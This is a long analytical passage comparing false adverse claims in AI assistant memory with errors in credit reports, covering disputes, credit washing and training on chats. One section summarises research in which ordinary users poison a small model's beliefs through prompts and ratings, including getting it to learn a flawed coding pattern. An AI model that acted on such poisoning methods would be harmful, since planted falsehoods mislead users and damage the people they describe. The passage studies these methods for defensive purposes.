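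The rise between the two surveys doesn't show that reports got worse. In 2024 Consumer Reports worked with a new partner, WorkMoney, which texted its members, and about 35% of respondents had household incomes below $20,000. Four months earlier, Consumer Reports had surveyed a representative sample of 2,087 adults, and 11% of those who had ever checked a report had spotted an error. That survey relied on people's memories, while the 2024 volunteers had just read their reports, so 11% may be too low. Kiplinger's *The Hidden Credit Report Crisis That Could Cost You Thousands* says errors are increasing, but it relies on the volunteers and on a record number of complaints, which can rise simply because more people check their reports.

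Volunteer surveys can also miss errors. About a quarter of the people who answered in 2024 said they couldn't get their credit report. One said Experian had tried to verify their identity with questions about an ex-husband and his wife. Someone whose file is badly mixed up with another person's may never see their report, and so can't tell the survey about the errors in it.

### From a whole file to a single claim

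The break-even rule requires the probability *q* that a particular claim is false. None of these studies measured that, because they counted people or reports with at least one error. If a file has *n* items, each is wrong with probability *q*, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error is

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

If each item in a file of 30 independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that the file contains at least one error is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or 26%. This shows how a low error rate per item can produce a high one per person, but the match with the FTC's 26% is a coincidence. The FTC couldn't calculate a rate per item for the whole sample because it had no count of all the items in the reports.

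The errors in real credit files also don't look independent. In the example, people with at least one error would average 1.15 errors each. The 262 people in the FTC study disputed at least 934 different items, or about 3.6 each, and disputed 376 of those items with more than one bureau. One stolen identity or wrongly merged file can produce several errors, so an average rate can hide a small group of people whose files are mostly wrong.

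The FTC study allows a rough estimate for one kind of adverse claim, debts in collection. The average report listed about one, so the 2,968 reports contained roughly 3,000. Participants disputed 502 of these entries, or about 17%, and the bureaus changed 267, or about 9%. The reports also listed nearly 58,000 accounts, and the bureaus made 395 changes to account information, which is less than 1%. This suggests that adverse items are wrong much more often than ordinary ones, though people also have more reason to dispute items that hurt them, which must explain some of the difference.

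The FTC didn't publish these rates per item, and they are too crude to apply to Maya's note. But they show why the unit matters. If the error limit for advising her friend is 10%, an assistant that used the 26% rate for people would discard every claim, while one that used the 1% rate for ordinary accounts would keep them all. A 9% rate would be just low enough for the assistant to use the claim.

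The number of errors per user will also rise as assistants remember more. Turner and colleagues point out that if a bureau combines ten sources that are each wrong about 1% of people, nearly 10% of people will have an error in their file, even though no source has become less accurate. Dash and colleagues analysed the ChatGPT memories of 65 people, who had an average of 32 entries each. If that average doubled, more users would have a false entry, but the chance that the note about Daniel was false would stay the same.

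### What a successful dispute proves

The FTC called an error "confirmed" if a bureau changed the item after a dispute. This test is practical, but it can miss errors when a lender checks a dispute against its own faulty records and reports that the item is accurate. If the lender doesn't answer, the bureau must change or delete the item even if it was accurate, and the FTC couldn't tell those deletions from real corrections. Turner and colleagues add that some lenders change any disputed item by default, whatever their records show, while others trust their own records over a consumer's bank statements.

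Disputing an item is an unreliable test of whether it is accurate, because credit bureaus can reach different outcomes for the same item. If one bureau deletes a debt and another confirms it, at least one of them is wrong. When participants disputed an item with two bureaus, the bureaus handled it differently 23% of the time. With three bureaus, the figure was 31%.

Let *t* be the share of disputed items that really are wrong, *a* the chance that a bureau changes a wrong item, and *b* the chance that it changes a correct one. The share of disputed items that it changes is then

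*ta* + (1 − *t*)*b*

In the FTC study this was 55%, or 864 of 1,561 items with a known outcome. But very different values of *t* could have produced it:

| Chance that a wrong item changes (*a*) | Chance that a correct item changes (*b*) | Disputed items that are really wrong (*t*) |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 5% | 91% |
| 80% | 10% | 64% |
| 90% | 40% | 30% |

The values of *a* and *b* are invented, because the study couldn't measure either. The FTC did calculate that if every disputed item had been wrong, correcting them all would have raised the score on 11.6% of reports instead of 6.6%. Even the higher figure isn't a maximum, since participants may have missed some errors. They also had little reason to dispute mistakes in their favour, such as a missing late payment. The FTC went back to people with unresolved disputes in a follow-up study published in 2015.

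### A study of adverse claims in AI memory

A study of AI memory should start from individual adverse claims and check them against outside evidence, such as bank records, court judgments or dated photographs. It should also score five problems separately, because each calls for a different remedy:

| Problem | What researchers would compare | Example | Most relevant remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source's error | What Maya said in March with the facts at the time | Daniel had paid into an account she no longer checks | Corroboration or a dispute |
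| Assistant's distortion | The stored note with Maya's words | "Probably owes" became "owes" | A link to the original message |
| Staleness | The claim with the facts when the assistant uses it | Daniel paid in June | An expiry date |
| Wrong identity | The person in the note with the person in the question | The applicant is another Daniel Ortiz | An identity check |
| Harm in use | The answer given with the note and with a corrected one | The friend turns down a good tenant | A limit on purposes |

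DerivAudit already measures something close to the assistant's distortion, as does the figure of 84% of ChatGPT memories grounded in users' own words.

Separate scores would show where a developer should start. Suppose that 5% of claims are false when the source makes them. Of the rest, the assistant distorts 10%. Of those that survive both steps, 8% are out of date by the time the assistant uses them, and of those still current, it applies 3% to the wrong person. The share that passes all four checks is

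0.95 × 0.90 × 0.92 × 0.97 = 76%

so 24% have something wrong with them. If the assistant stopped distorting claims and the other rates stayed the same, that would fall to 15%. If every user told the truth and made no mistakes, it would only fall to 20%. With these invented rates, better note-taking would help more than asking for corroboration. A study might find the opposite.

To measure harm, researchers could borrow the FTC's method of recalculating scores from a saved file. They would ask the November question with the stored note, then again with a corrected note and everything else unchanged. They would have to repeat both versions many times because models can give different answers to the same question. The harm would be how much more often the assistant advised against Daniel with the stored note than with the corrected one. They should also remove true notes and count the useful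 warnings that disappear, because applying the break-even rule requires measuring the benefit as well as the harm.

Some claims can't be checked. If researchers sample 1,000 claims, can check only 600 and find 60 of those false, the error rate among the checked claims is 10%. The rate for the whole sample could be anything from 6% to 46%, depending on how many of the other 400 are false. Researchers should publish that range, because the claims they can't check may be wrong more or less often than the ones they can. For example, a claim about something that happened in private is harder to check than one about rent, and the two kinds may have different error rates.

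The study would have to be large. For an error rate near 10%, the number of claims that researchers would need for a margin of error of 2 percentage points is

*n* = 1.96² × 0.10 × 0.90 / 0.02² ≈ 864

If one stored memory in a hundred were an adverse claim about someone other than the user, researchers would have to search about 86,000 memories to find about 860 such claims. At 32 memories per user, that is some 2,700 accounts. They would need more accounts if a few users supplied most of the claims. They could search less by starting with accounts that mention tenants, employees or former partners, but they would then have to weight the results, because a sample full of disputes would exaggerate the overall rate.

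### Whose consent the study needs

For each set of reports, the FTC needed permission from only one person, the subject, who usually knew best whether the reports were right. With AI memory, Maya can donate her chats, but Daniel may be the one with proof that he paid. Researchers can't ask him for it without revealing what she told her assistant, and if they don't ask, they are studying him without his consent.

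To protect participants' privacy, the credit bureaus gave each person a code, and the FTC's staff saw credit data labeled with codes instead of names. Researchers could do the same when they compare a stored note with the original conversation, but to check a note against Daniel Ortiz's bank records, somebody has to know which Daniel Ortiz it describes. Removing his name may not hide him either, since Maya's last tenant would be easy to identify from the rest of the story.

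Researchers could instead recruit pairs, such as a landlord and a former tenant, and ask each person separately for permission before comparing any records. This would let researchers check both sides, but people on good terms would be more likely to agree, so the study would probably undercount serious accusations. The FTC's participants were also unusual, with more than twice as many accounts already under dispute as the people who ignored the invitation.

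Invented cases avoid most of these problems. Researchers could write 200 fictional tenancies, each in five versions in which the debt is real, reported by mistake, made up out of malice, planted by a document, or owed by another man of the same name. They would know the truth in all 1,000 cases. They could give an assistant the conversations, let it write its notes, and later ask it for advice about the tenant. Turner and colleagues suggested a similar test for credit reports, in which researchers would deliberately add errors and see how many of them consumers noticed.

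These tests could measure how often an assistant distorts a claim, keeps using it after the facts change, applies it to the wrong person or gives harmful advice because of it. Researchers would still need real claims from people who had agreed to the checks to find out how often real landlords are mistaken, or how often real debts are paid off without the assistant being told. Malicious claims would remain the hardest to count, because a user who invented a debt is unlikely to donate her chats to a study that will check them against her tenant's bank statements.

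## Whether disputes correct errors or erase true information

If Daniel disputes Maya's note, someone has to decide whether to keep it, often without knowing which of them is right. Credit bureaus face the same problem with the tens of millions of disputes they receive every year, according to NCLC. They keep some false items even after repeated disputes, and they delete some true ones.

### Errors that survive repeated disputes

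The credit report of Rebecca Sheppard, an accountant in Colorado, listed her ex-husband's $240,000 student loan as hers. ProPublica (2026) reports that the error cut her credit score by about 85 points and endangered her plan to move with her disabled father into a more accessible home. She disputed the loan twice with the three credit bureaus, then complained to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. All three credit bureaus replied that they had verified the debt as hers. In December 2025 she sent another dispute by certified mail, with a letter from the loan's account manager confirming that she wasn't responsible. TransUnion replied by postcard that it believed the dispute had not come from her. In January she sued all three credit bureaus.

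NCLC describes a process that may explain how a bureau can "verify" a debt someone doesn't owe. The bureau uploads the dispute, sends the lender a code of two or three digits, and accepts whatever the lender replies, even if the consumer has a court judgment in her favour. A lender with faulty records will then confirm its own error, as Maya would if she checked the wrong bank account.

NCLC campaigns for consumers, but the staffing figures ProPublica reports fit its account. In 2021 TransUnion had 171 workers responding to disputes over 38 million items, or about 222,000 items per worker. If they had handled every item by hand in a 2,000-hour working year, they would have had about 32 seconds per item. Software presumably dealt with many of the items, so this isn't how long the workers spent, but few disputes can have received a careful reading. TransUnion says it has since added staff,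 without saying how many.

Some federal courts have made errors harder to remove by excusing bureaus when a dispute is "legal" or when the error is not "objective and verifiable". NCLC describes a Florida case in which a thief pleaded guilty to identity theft and fraud, but the bureau and the card lender still refused to remove the account from the victim's report. The court held neither responsible. NCLC argues that such rulings make consumers prove their innocence, although the Act requires bureaus to delete whatever they can't verify.

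An AI company could easily make the same excuse. Suppose Daniel withheld three months' rent because Maya wouldn't repair the boiler. Whether he owed the money may then depend on housing law, and a bank statement won't settle it. The company can still correct the note without deciding the legal question, by recording that he withheld the rent over a repair.

### What the regulator's complaint figures measure

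Sheppard's complaint to the CFPB was separate from her disputes. A dispute goes to a bureau and starts the investigation that the Act requires, whereas the CFPB forwards a complaint to the company and publishes how the company says it responded. ProPublica analysed the complaints because nobody publishes the outcomes of disputes sent directly to the bureaus. In these figures, "relief" usually means that a company says it changed something on the consumer's report.

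| Bureau | Complaints closed with relief | Dealings with the CFPB |
|---|---|---|
| Experian | Nearly 20% in 2024, under 1% in 2025 | The CFPB sued it over its handling of disputes, and the case continues |
| TransUnion | Steady for several years, then roughly half as often by October 2025 | The CFPB approved an action in July 2024 but never brought it |
| Equifax | No similar fall | In January 2025 it agreed to pay $15 million and reform how it handles disputes |

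The falls coincided with the Trump administration's cuts to the CFPB, whose acting director ordered a stop to nearly all work in February 2025. The bureaus told ProPublica that many complaints are illegitimate, including a large number from credit repair firms, which charge people to challenge negative items. Experian said it investigates "all legitimate" complaints but didn't answer specific questions about the fall. TransUnion said it now sends poorly documented complaints from third parties to an internal channel. This change may explain some of TransUnion's fall, but the results of complaints sent to that channel aren't public either.

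A flood of bad complaints should have affected Equifax too. In *How the CFPB Complaint Database Was Overrun by Credit Washers*, McKenna (2026) found that copies of one widely used letter arrived about three at a time, as one consumer complained to all three bureaus at once. Bad complaints alone therefore don't explain why Experian's relief almost disappeared while Equifax's mostly kept up. The threat of enforcement is a plausible reason for the difference, though Equifax's agreement with the CFPB doesn't specifically mention complaints.

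A bureau that grants relief more often is not necessarily more accurate. Suppose that 20 of every 100 complaints are justified. A bureau that grants relief on only one of the 100 leaves at least 19 justified complaints without it. A bureau that grants relief on 40 does so for at least 20 unjustified complaints, and may delete true items from those people's files. Equifax's steadier rate could come from correcting more errors, erasing more true debts, or both. To find out, someone would have to reinvestigate a random sample of complaints, including ones the bureau had rejected.

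The 40% in that example is close to the average. According to the CFPB's *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026), companies closed 40% of the credit reporting complaints they received in 2025 with non-monetary relief and 51% with only an explanation. The average covers lenders as well as bureaus and doesn't show Experian's near-zero rate. The published relief rates may also be somewhat too low, because the CFPB's reviews found that when companies chose the wrong category, they most often reported an explanation for a consumer who had received relief. Companies also returned about 469,800 complaints of all kinds as suspected fraud. One national bureau, which the CFPB doesn't name, returned more than 90% of these.

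Credit bureaus and consumers often disagree about whether a dispute has taken place. In the CFPB's *Annual report of credit and consumer reporting complaints* (2025), about 90% of people who complained said they had already tried to fix the problem with the bureau. Equifax confirmed an earlier dispute in about 37% of cases and TransUnion in about 30%, while Experian confirmed earlier disputes at least as often as consumers reported them. The bureaus serve much the same public, so differences this large probably reflect their record-keeping or definitions more than their customers' behaviour.

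This disagreement matters because the CFPB now tells people to dispute an error with the credit bureau before complaining, and its portal warns that it may not process complaints from people who haven't. The Senate Banking Committee's *Warren, Duckworth, Kim, Blunt Rochester Press Credit Reporting Companies on Abandoning Consumers* (2026) calls these warnings additional hurdles and announces that four Democratic senators have written to all three credit bureaus about how they handle complaints. An AI company could prevent at least this disagreement by issuing a numbered receipt for every dispute.

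### People who stop disputing

For its 2015 follow-up, the FTC surveyed 121 participants from its 2012 study whose disputes the credit bureaus hadn't resolved in their favour. Of these, 37 now accepted that the disputed information was right, but 84 still thought at least some of it was wrong. Half of those 84 (42) planned to give up, 38 planned to continue disputing it and four were undecided.

The 37 people who changed their minds show that a bureau isn't necessarily at fault when it rejects a dispute. They had gone through their reports with a trained helper and still objected to something they later accepted. Some of the other 84 may also have been mistaken, since the survey recorded only what they believed. But a company can't treat silence after a rejected dispute as agreement, because half of the people who still saw an error were about to stop disputing it.

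The FTC also checked whether negative items came back after bureaus had removed them. It found two cases, or about 1% of the people whose reports the bureaus had changed. That is reassuring for the rule against reinsertion, but an assistant would have more trouble keeping a removed claim out of its memory. Software can usually recognise a returning debt by its account number, but Maya could describe the same unpaid rent in completely different words.

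### How people erase accurate items

Credit washing is the practice of disputing accurate negative items on a credit report as errors or identity theft to get them deleted. The fastest method uses section 605B of the FCRA (15 U.S.C. § 1681c-2). After a consumer submits an identity theft report, the bureau has four business days to block the items she attributes to the theft. An ordinary dispute can take 30 days.

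Real victims need that speed, because they could otherwise lose a flat or a job over a thief's unpaid loans while the bureau waits for the lender to reply. The Act lets a bureau refuse or lift a block if it reasonably concludes that the consumer misrepresented the facts. But four days is little time to establish that, so a false report can succeed at least temporarily.

McKenna, who writes about fraud, counted 52 published complaints citing this section in 2015 and 140,101 in 2025. Growth in identity theft could explain some of the increase. But 74% of all complaints citing it were in groups of ten or more with closely matching text, which suggests that many people used the same letters or services.

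In August 2026 a federal court temporarily halted Credit Glory, a network of 17 related companies, at the FTC's request. According to Lassen News' *FTC stops sprawling credit repair scheme that scammed consumers*, which reprints the FTC's announcement, the network took nearly $200 million from consumers through unlawful charges. The FTC alleges that the network disputed legitimate debts and sometimes filed false identity theft reports without its customers' knowledge. In 2022 the FTC made a similar allegation against Turbo Solutions, another credit repair company. The court has not yet decided the case against Credit Glory.

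The Credit Glory case is evidence that companies sell credit washing, but the FTC says that neither the disputes nor the false reports improved customers' scores. The case also shows that a dispute in someone's name may not come from that person. An AI company that received an objection from "Daniel Ortiz" would have to make sure that Daniel had sent it and knew what was in it.

Losing accurate information can hurt the person it describes, too. Kwami Abdul-Bey told ProPublica that an accurate record of his mortgage had wrongly disappeared from his credit file. He had made payments for a decade, but lenders told him he didn't have enough years of credit, and he couldn't refinance his home or car. Similarly, if an assistant removed everything about Daniel after a dispute, it might lose Maya's remark that he had looked after the flat well.

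### Whether copied letters get better results

McKenna tried to measure the scale of the problem by comparing 3,837,184 complaints whose text the CFPB had published between 2015 and 2026. After standardising details such as dates and amounts, he found that 43.0% matched at least one other complaint word for word. The figure for 2025 was 59.3%. He then grouped longer complaints whose text was at least 82% similar, and singled out groups that appeared in at least three states and on at least three dates. One person sending the same letter repeatedly would be unlikely to produce such a group.

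Those groups contained 1,328,263 complaints. Companies closed 45.8% of them with non-monetary relief, compared with 20.6% of the rest. McKenna concludes that "the strategy pays". He prepared and wrote the report with Claude Fable 5, one of Anthropic's models, and gives complaint numbers so readers can check its examples.

The comparison exaggerates how much the letters help. About 90% of the templated complaints were about the three big bureaus, compared with only 40% of the others, and many other kinds of company rarely grant this sort of relief. If the bureaus granted it in 40% of cases and everyone else in 10%, regardless of who wrote the letter, 37% of the templated complaints and 22% of the others would get relief. That difference, which has nothing to do with the letters, would account for more than half of the actual gap. A fairer test would compare templated and original complaints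 about the same problem, at the same bureau, in the same month.

A shared template also doesn't prove a claim false, as McKenna acknowledges. The FTC publishes a sample letter for disputing errors, and McKenna found two widely copied versions of it in which somebody had changed "dispute" to "delete". A person with a real error might buy a letter online for $5 or ask a chatbot to write one. Relief can mean a small correction, so the 608,680 templated complaints that ended in relief did not necessarily all erase a debt.

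Outsiders may not be able to repeat this analysis on new complaints. In August 2026 the CFPB said it would stop publishing complaint narratives because they are one-sided, as Berry (2026) reports in *CFPB will no longer publish consumer complaint narratives*. The concern is reasonable, since a complaint is an unverified accusation against a company. But without the text, researchers will find it harder to detect copied letters and honest complaints that a bureau has ignored.

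### Two default rules for 1,000 disputes

The bureau could easily avoid both failures if it always knew who was right. When it doesn't know, the result depends on its default. Suppose it receives 1,000 disputes, and 200 of the disputed items are false and 800 are true.

The bureau could delete any item it can't verify. If it never verifies a false item, this removes all 200 false items. But lenders lose records and miss deadlines, so suppose 30% of the 800 true items also go unverified. The bureau then deletes 240 true items, which is more than the number of false ones.

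The other option is to keep whatever nobody can disprove. All 800 true items stay, but if only 30% of the 200 false ones can be disproved, the other 140 stay too.

In practice verification may mean little more than asking the lender. Suppose that lenders wrongly confirm 60% of the false items from their own faulty records, and still fail to answer for 30% of the true ones. The bureau would then leave most of the errors in place and also delete a large number of true items:

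| Default rule | False items deleted | False items kept | True items deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete unless properly verified | 200 | 0 | 240 |
| Keep unless disproved | 60 | 140 | 0 |
| Delete unless the lender confirms | 80 | 120 | 240 |

The invented figures in the last row could describe the American system fairly well, since both failures can occur under one rule. Sheppard's loan stayed because someone confirmed it, and a true debt can be removed because nobody confirms it.

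Which default is better depends on the same harm and benefit as in the break-even rule. Let *F* be the number of justified disputes and *T* the number of unjustified ones. Let *u* be the share of true items that go unverified and *k* the share of false ones that somebody can disprove. If verification is reliable, deleting by default does less damage when

*H* / *B* > *uT* / ((1 − *k*)*F*)

With the figures above, the right-hand side is 240/140, or about 1.7. Using the earlier ratios for Maya's note, an assistant should drop an unverified claim when advising her friend, because the harm is nine times the benefit. It could still use the claim to help her write to Daniel, because the harm and benefit are equal.

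Careless verification changes this a great deal. If the source simply confirms 60% of the false claims, deletion by default removes only 20 more false claims than the other rule, but also 240 more true ones. It is then worthwhile only if a false claim does more than 12 times as much harm as a true one does good. Deletion by default would therefore be ruled out even for advice to the friend, but it would still make sense for a list that many landlords share.

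An assistant that treated Maya's "yes" as verification would be in this position, or a worse one, since she would probably say yes even if she were lying or mistaken. The company should therefore accept only evidence such as a bank record as verification, and treat her answer as a repetition of her original claim.

### When disputes cost almost nothing

Many unjustified disputes have a similar effect. If 5,000 of them are added to the 1,000 and nothing else changes, deletion by default removes 1,740 true items along with the same 200 false ones. Even with reliable verification, deletion by default would be justified only if the harm from a false item were more than 12 times the benefit of a true one.

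Software has made it easy to file complaints in such large numbers. The CFPB received 6.6 million complaints in 2025, more than twice as many as in 2024. *CFPB makes changes to complaint portal, citing abuse* (Berry, 2026) reports that the regulator blames credit repair firms and social media influencers. The CFPB also says in its annual report that language models and AI agents help people flood the system with repetitive and spurious complaints.

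McKenna cites 103 complaints in which the filer had left in a chatbot's opening line, such as an offer to draft a letter. In McKenna's example of a group of 9,617 complaints citing the identity theft section, 9,345 had unique wording, which suggests that software had rewritten the same letter thousands of times to get past filters for duplicates.

Disputes with an assistant would be even easier to automate. A person's own AI agent could file disputes with every AI company each month, objecting to every possible accusation, without anyone reading a note or finding a lender's address. A guilty subject has the most reason to set this up, because he has a true claim to hide and knows roughly what it says, while an innocent one may not know that anyone has accused him.

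That difference affects what a dispute is worth as evidence. Suppose that 10% of adverse claims are false, and consider three invented patterns of filing:

| Who files | Share of false claims disputed | Share of true claims disputed | Disputed claims that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who can see the claim and have to make some effort | 60% | 10% | 40% |
| Software, for almost everyone | 95% | 95% | 10% |
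| People who only suspect that a claim exists | 2% | 20% | 1% |

When people can read the claim and filing takes effort, a dispute is a useful sign of an error. When software files disputes for everyone, the company learns nothing from them, because disputed claims are false as often as claims in general. A weakness of the blind challenge, in which Daniel has to guess what someone has said about him, is that disputed claims are more likely to be true than claims in general.

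The company still shouldn't hold the dispute against Daniel. If it did, an innocent man who suspected his old landlord of spreading a story about him would be safer keeping quiet. The company should give the filing itself no weight either way and consider only the evidence submitted with it. A record sent directly by Daniel's bank, with his permission, would be much stronger evidence than a picture of a statement, which software can also forge easily.

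### Screening and suspending

In June 2026 the CFPB responded to the surge in complaints by adding identity verification, a declaration that the complaint is true, and a waiting period to its portal, according to McKenna. PYMNTS's *CFPB Revises Complaint Portal After Credit Reporting Surge* (2026) says the changes are also meant to remind people to use their dispute rights with the credit bureau before complaining to the CFPB.

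An AI company could copy some of these measures. Checking identity and limiting how many disputes one person can file would stop a firm like Credit Glory from sending thousands in other people's names. But these checks wouldn't stop a tenant who did leave owing rent from filing one false dispute under his own name, and requiring him to declare that it was true would do little to deter him.

Screening disputes by style would be worse, because a filter that rejected copied or AI-written disputes would also reject those from honest people who needed help with the wording. ProPublica reports that the CFPB and a House subcommittee found that the bureaus' systems for detecting third parties were too broad and dismissed legitimate concerns. Sheppard's postcard from TransUnion shows how this can affect someone with good evidence. Even a small error rate matters, because people who have already tried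 several times are likely to go through the filter more than once.

The company can reduce the damage from both kinds of mistake by suspending a claim, at least for advice to others, while it looks into Daniel's evidence. If the evidence holds up, the company would correct the note. If not, the assistant could use the claim again, which would be impossible if the company had deleted it at once.

How quickly the assistant suspends a disputed claim should depend on the subject's evidence. Suppose Daniel says the debt belongs to another man of the same name, and proves that he was living in a different city when Maya's tenant was in her flat. The assistant could suspend the claim against him immediately, much as a credit bureau blocks a loan taken out by an identity thief. If he only denies the debt, the assistant should ask Maya for evidence first. If he files again with nothing new, it shouldn't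 suspend the claim again, since otherwise an automated dispute each month could keep a true claim out of use permanently.

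## Whether false claims can be kept out of trained models or removed from them

Expiry dates, source fields and disputes all need a stored note to act on. If the company behind Maya's assistant also trains a model on her March conversation, what the model learns about Daniel has no note of its own. Let *θ* be the model's weights and *x* a piece of the conversation. One step of training changes the weights to

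*θ*′ = *θ* − *η*∇ℓ(*θ*, *x*)

where ℓ measures how badly the model predicts *x*, ∇ℓ shows how that error changes with each weight, and *η* sets the size of the step. The step alters a vast number of weights very slightly, and later steps alter the same weights again. None of them records that Maya made the claim, when she made it or whether anyone confirmed it.

A claim trained into a model can also reach more people than a note can. Only Maya's account can retrieve her note, but everyone who uses a model gets answers from the same weights, so a landlord who has never met her could in principle get an answer based on her remark.

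The break-even rule is therefore much stricter for training. A model can learn to help landlords with unpaid rent without learning Daniel's name, and Maya's friend can still get the warning from the note. Teaching the model the claim therefore has almost no benefit, but it could harm Daniel whenever a landlord asks about him. If the harm were 999 times the benefit, the developer should train on the claim only if it had less than a 0.1% chance of being false, a standard that Maya's word can't meet.

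A model is unlikely to repeat something that one person mentioned once. *LLMs Are Not Databases*, a brief by Kristian Stout for the US think tank ICLE, reviews the evidence and finds that models mostly reproduce text that appeared many times in their training data. In one experiment it cites, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues generated more than 600,000 passages with GPT-2. They checked 1,800 by hand and confirmed that 604 copied training text, so the total number of copied passages was probably higher. Such tests also look for exact or nearly exact copying, so they could miss a false claim that a model repeats in different words.

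### Which developers train on chats

*User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) compared the privacy policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All six companies appeared to train on users' chats by default, and some offered no way to opt out. Developers might also train on uploaded files and on health or biometric details mentioned in chats. Four of the six appeared to train on children's chats, and some companies kept chats indefinitely.

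The study says it used the policies in force in May 2025, which doesn't fit Anthropic. Until August of that year, Anthropic trained on chats only if users submitted feedback, according to MacRumors' *Anthropic Will Now Train Claude on Your Chats* (2025). The finding matches what Anthropic did afterwards. More recent terms are available for three of the six:

| Developer | When it trains on personal accounts' chats | What opting out leaves in place |
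|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Unless the user opts out or uses a temporary chat | Earlier conversations, since the opt-out covers only new ones |
| Anthropic | If the user's training setting is on | Chats in training runs that have already started |
| Google | If the "Keep Activity" setting is on | Anything the user later sends as feedback |

The OpenAI row comes from OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, and the detail about unfinished training runs comes from BGR's *Anthropic Will Train Claude On Your Chats*. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks company policies, quotes Google's terms. OpenAI and Anthropic don't apply these defaults to business products.

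Feedback is an easy exception to overlook. If Maya has turned training off but clicks the thumbs-up under the advice about Daniel, Anthropic may still use that conversation, according to Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?*

Each of these settings applies only to the user's own account. Daniel may have turned off training in his, but that doesn't cover what Maya types about him. Even if Maya has opted out too, her letting agent may not have.

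### What developers filter out

Anthropic removes the link between a chat and the user's identity before training, and says it filters or obscures "sensitive data". Removing the link protects Maya, because her email address no longer accompanies the conversation, but it leaves Daniel's name in the text. OpenAI states a broader commitment in *Consumer privacy*, which says the company works to remove personal identifiers from training data "wherever possible". In these statements, neither company explains whether an accusation of unpaid rent counts as sensitive, or how often its filters miss a name.

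On 4 December 2026, the Data Protection Commission, which enforces the GDPR in Ireland, announced in its *DPC statement on AI agents* (2026) that several technology companies had dropped plans to train models on private messages that their AI agents can access. They did so after the Commission told them that such training breaks the law and intrudes on non-users as well as users. It added that people who write to someone with an AI agent probably don't know that the agent can read their messages.

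Those commitments would protect Daniel if Maya's letting agent emailed her about the rent and her assistant could read her inbox, but they don't cover the sentence she typed into the chat herself. For ordinary training, the Commission reminded people of their right to opt out, which again helps the account holder.

### What one user's ratings can teach a model

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an ordinary user could teach a model something false using only prompts and ratings. A malicious user can't write the model's answers, but can ask questions that sometimes lead the model to make the false statement, then rate the answers that contain it highly. A developer that trains on ratings will treat those answers as examples of what users want.

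The researchers mainly used Zephyr-7B-beta, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and checked their results on another model of the same size. They trained it on 2,000 rated answers, of which 10% supported the falsehood and the rest came from a public collection of ordinary feedback. They then asked it about the subject, both with a choice between a true and a false statement and with an open question.

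The researchers first put the false examples directly into the training data, which ordinary users cannot do, to find out how much this kind of training could teach the model. The model then chose the falsehood about an invented creature 97% of the time and repeated it in 93% of open-ended answers. Its score on a general knowledge test fell only from 63.2% to 62.9%, so a developer who monitored only such scores would not have noticed that the model had learned the falsehood.

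Ordinary users had less success:

| What the user tried to teach | Falsehood chosen from two options | Falsehood in open answers |
|---|---|---|
| Facts about invented things | 51% or 65%, depending on the method (5% before) | The model went back to its usual answer |
| False financial news | 81% (34% before) | The model went back to its usual answer |
| A security flaw in computer code | 53% | 60% |

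With only two options, random guessing would score about 51%. The model no longer reliably rejected the falsehood, but it hadn't firmly adopted it either. The invented facts and false news appeared in open answers only after training with far more false examples, and even when 5,000 of the 10,000 examples were false, they appeared just 16% of the time. The flaw in computer code carried over better, perhaps because the model could already write code that way and training only had to make it do so more often.

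Daniel's case is closest to that of the invented creature, because a model is unlikely to know anything about him beforehand. That suggests a model wouldn't mention the story about his rent unprompted. But a landlord who asks "Should I accept Daniel Ortiz, yes or no?" is offering two options, and the falsehood appeared most often in answers to questions of that kind.

Hillel and colleagues also varied the amount of ordinary feedback. When they mixed 100 false news examples with 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the falsehood 73% of the time. The number of false examples mattered more than their share of the total. If this holds at larger scales, a developer can't count on feedback from millions of honest users to outweigh false feedback from one dishonest user.

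The study shows that users' ratings can change what a small model treats as fact, but leaves open how many ratings it would take to change ChatGPT. The effect may not hold at a larger scale, since a hundred examples among ten million would be a thousand times more diluted than anything in the study's test. The researchers simulated the ratings and didn't train any commercial model, and companies may have safeguards that outsiders can't see. The subjects were few and none was a private individual. With a second training method, the reported effects were only 11% on the two-option questions and 5% in open answers. The researchers call these effects comparable to their main results, but they look much weaker.

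### Keeping a claim out of training

Developers can act before training, after it, or when the model answers:

| Remedy | What it removes | What can remain or return |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering out accusations | Examples that the filter recognises | Accusations in unusual wording |
| Masking names | The link between the claim and a name | A story that identifies the subject anyway |
| Requiring many independent users | Claims that come from one account | Rumours that many people repeat |
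| Blocking outputs | The claim in one product's answers | Whatever the weights contain |
| Retraining | What the model learned from deleted examples | The claim, if any copy stays in the data |
| Unlearning | Some of the model's tendency to make the claim | The claim, when someone asks in another way |

Filtering and masking look the most promising because the model loses so little by never seeing the claim. OpenAI has released a small masking model called Privacy Filter. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI releases open source model that strips personal data from text*, it labels eight kinds of content, including names, addresses and dates. Developers can set it to catch more personal data but also mask some harmless words, or to mask less and miss more names. The first setting is better for training on chats, because a missed name could attach an accusation to a real person, while masking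 a harmless word barely affects the model.

An imperfect filter can still be useful. If a liar submits 200 examples about Daniel and the filter misses 1% of names at random, about two examples get through. That is far fewer than the 100 that changed the small model's answers about financial news. But the errors may not be random. A filter that fails to recognise an unusual surname could miss it all 200 times. Masking the name also leaves the rest of the story, which may still identify him.

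Removing duplicates from the training data helps too, because repetition makes a model likely to reproduce text. OpenAI says in *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* that it removes duplicates, and ICLE reports that doing so can cut exact copying by a factor of ten. But a duplicate filter would miss an accusation that software had reworded, as with the complaint letters about credit reports.

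A threshold would deal more directly with a single person who lies. The developer could train on a claim about a named person only if it came from, say, 50 unrelated accounts. This would exclude Maya's remark, whether true or false. A rumour that spread on social media might still qualify, even if it all came from one post, and someone could get a false claim past the threshold by opening 50 accounts.

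To count accounts, the developer has to know which chats came from the same user, but Anthropic removes that link for privacy before it uses the chats. It would have to count the accounts before removing the link, or replace each user's identity with a code.

Differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one example can influence a trained model, gets at the same problem. Let *D* and *D*′ be two sets of training data that differ in a single example, *A* the training procedure and *S* any set of possible resulting models. The procedure meets the standard if

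P(*A*(*D*) ∈ *S*) ≤ *e*^ε · P(*A*(*D*′) ∈ *S*)

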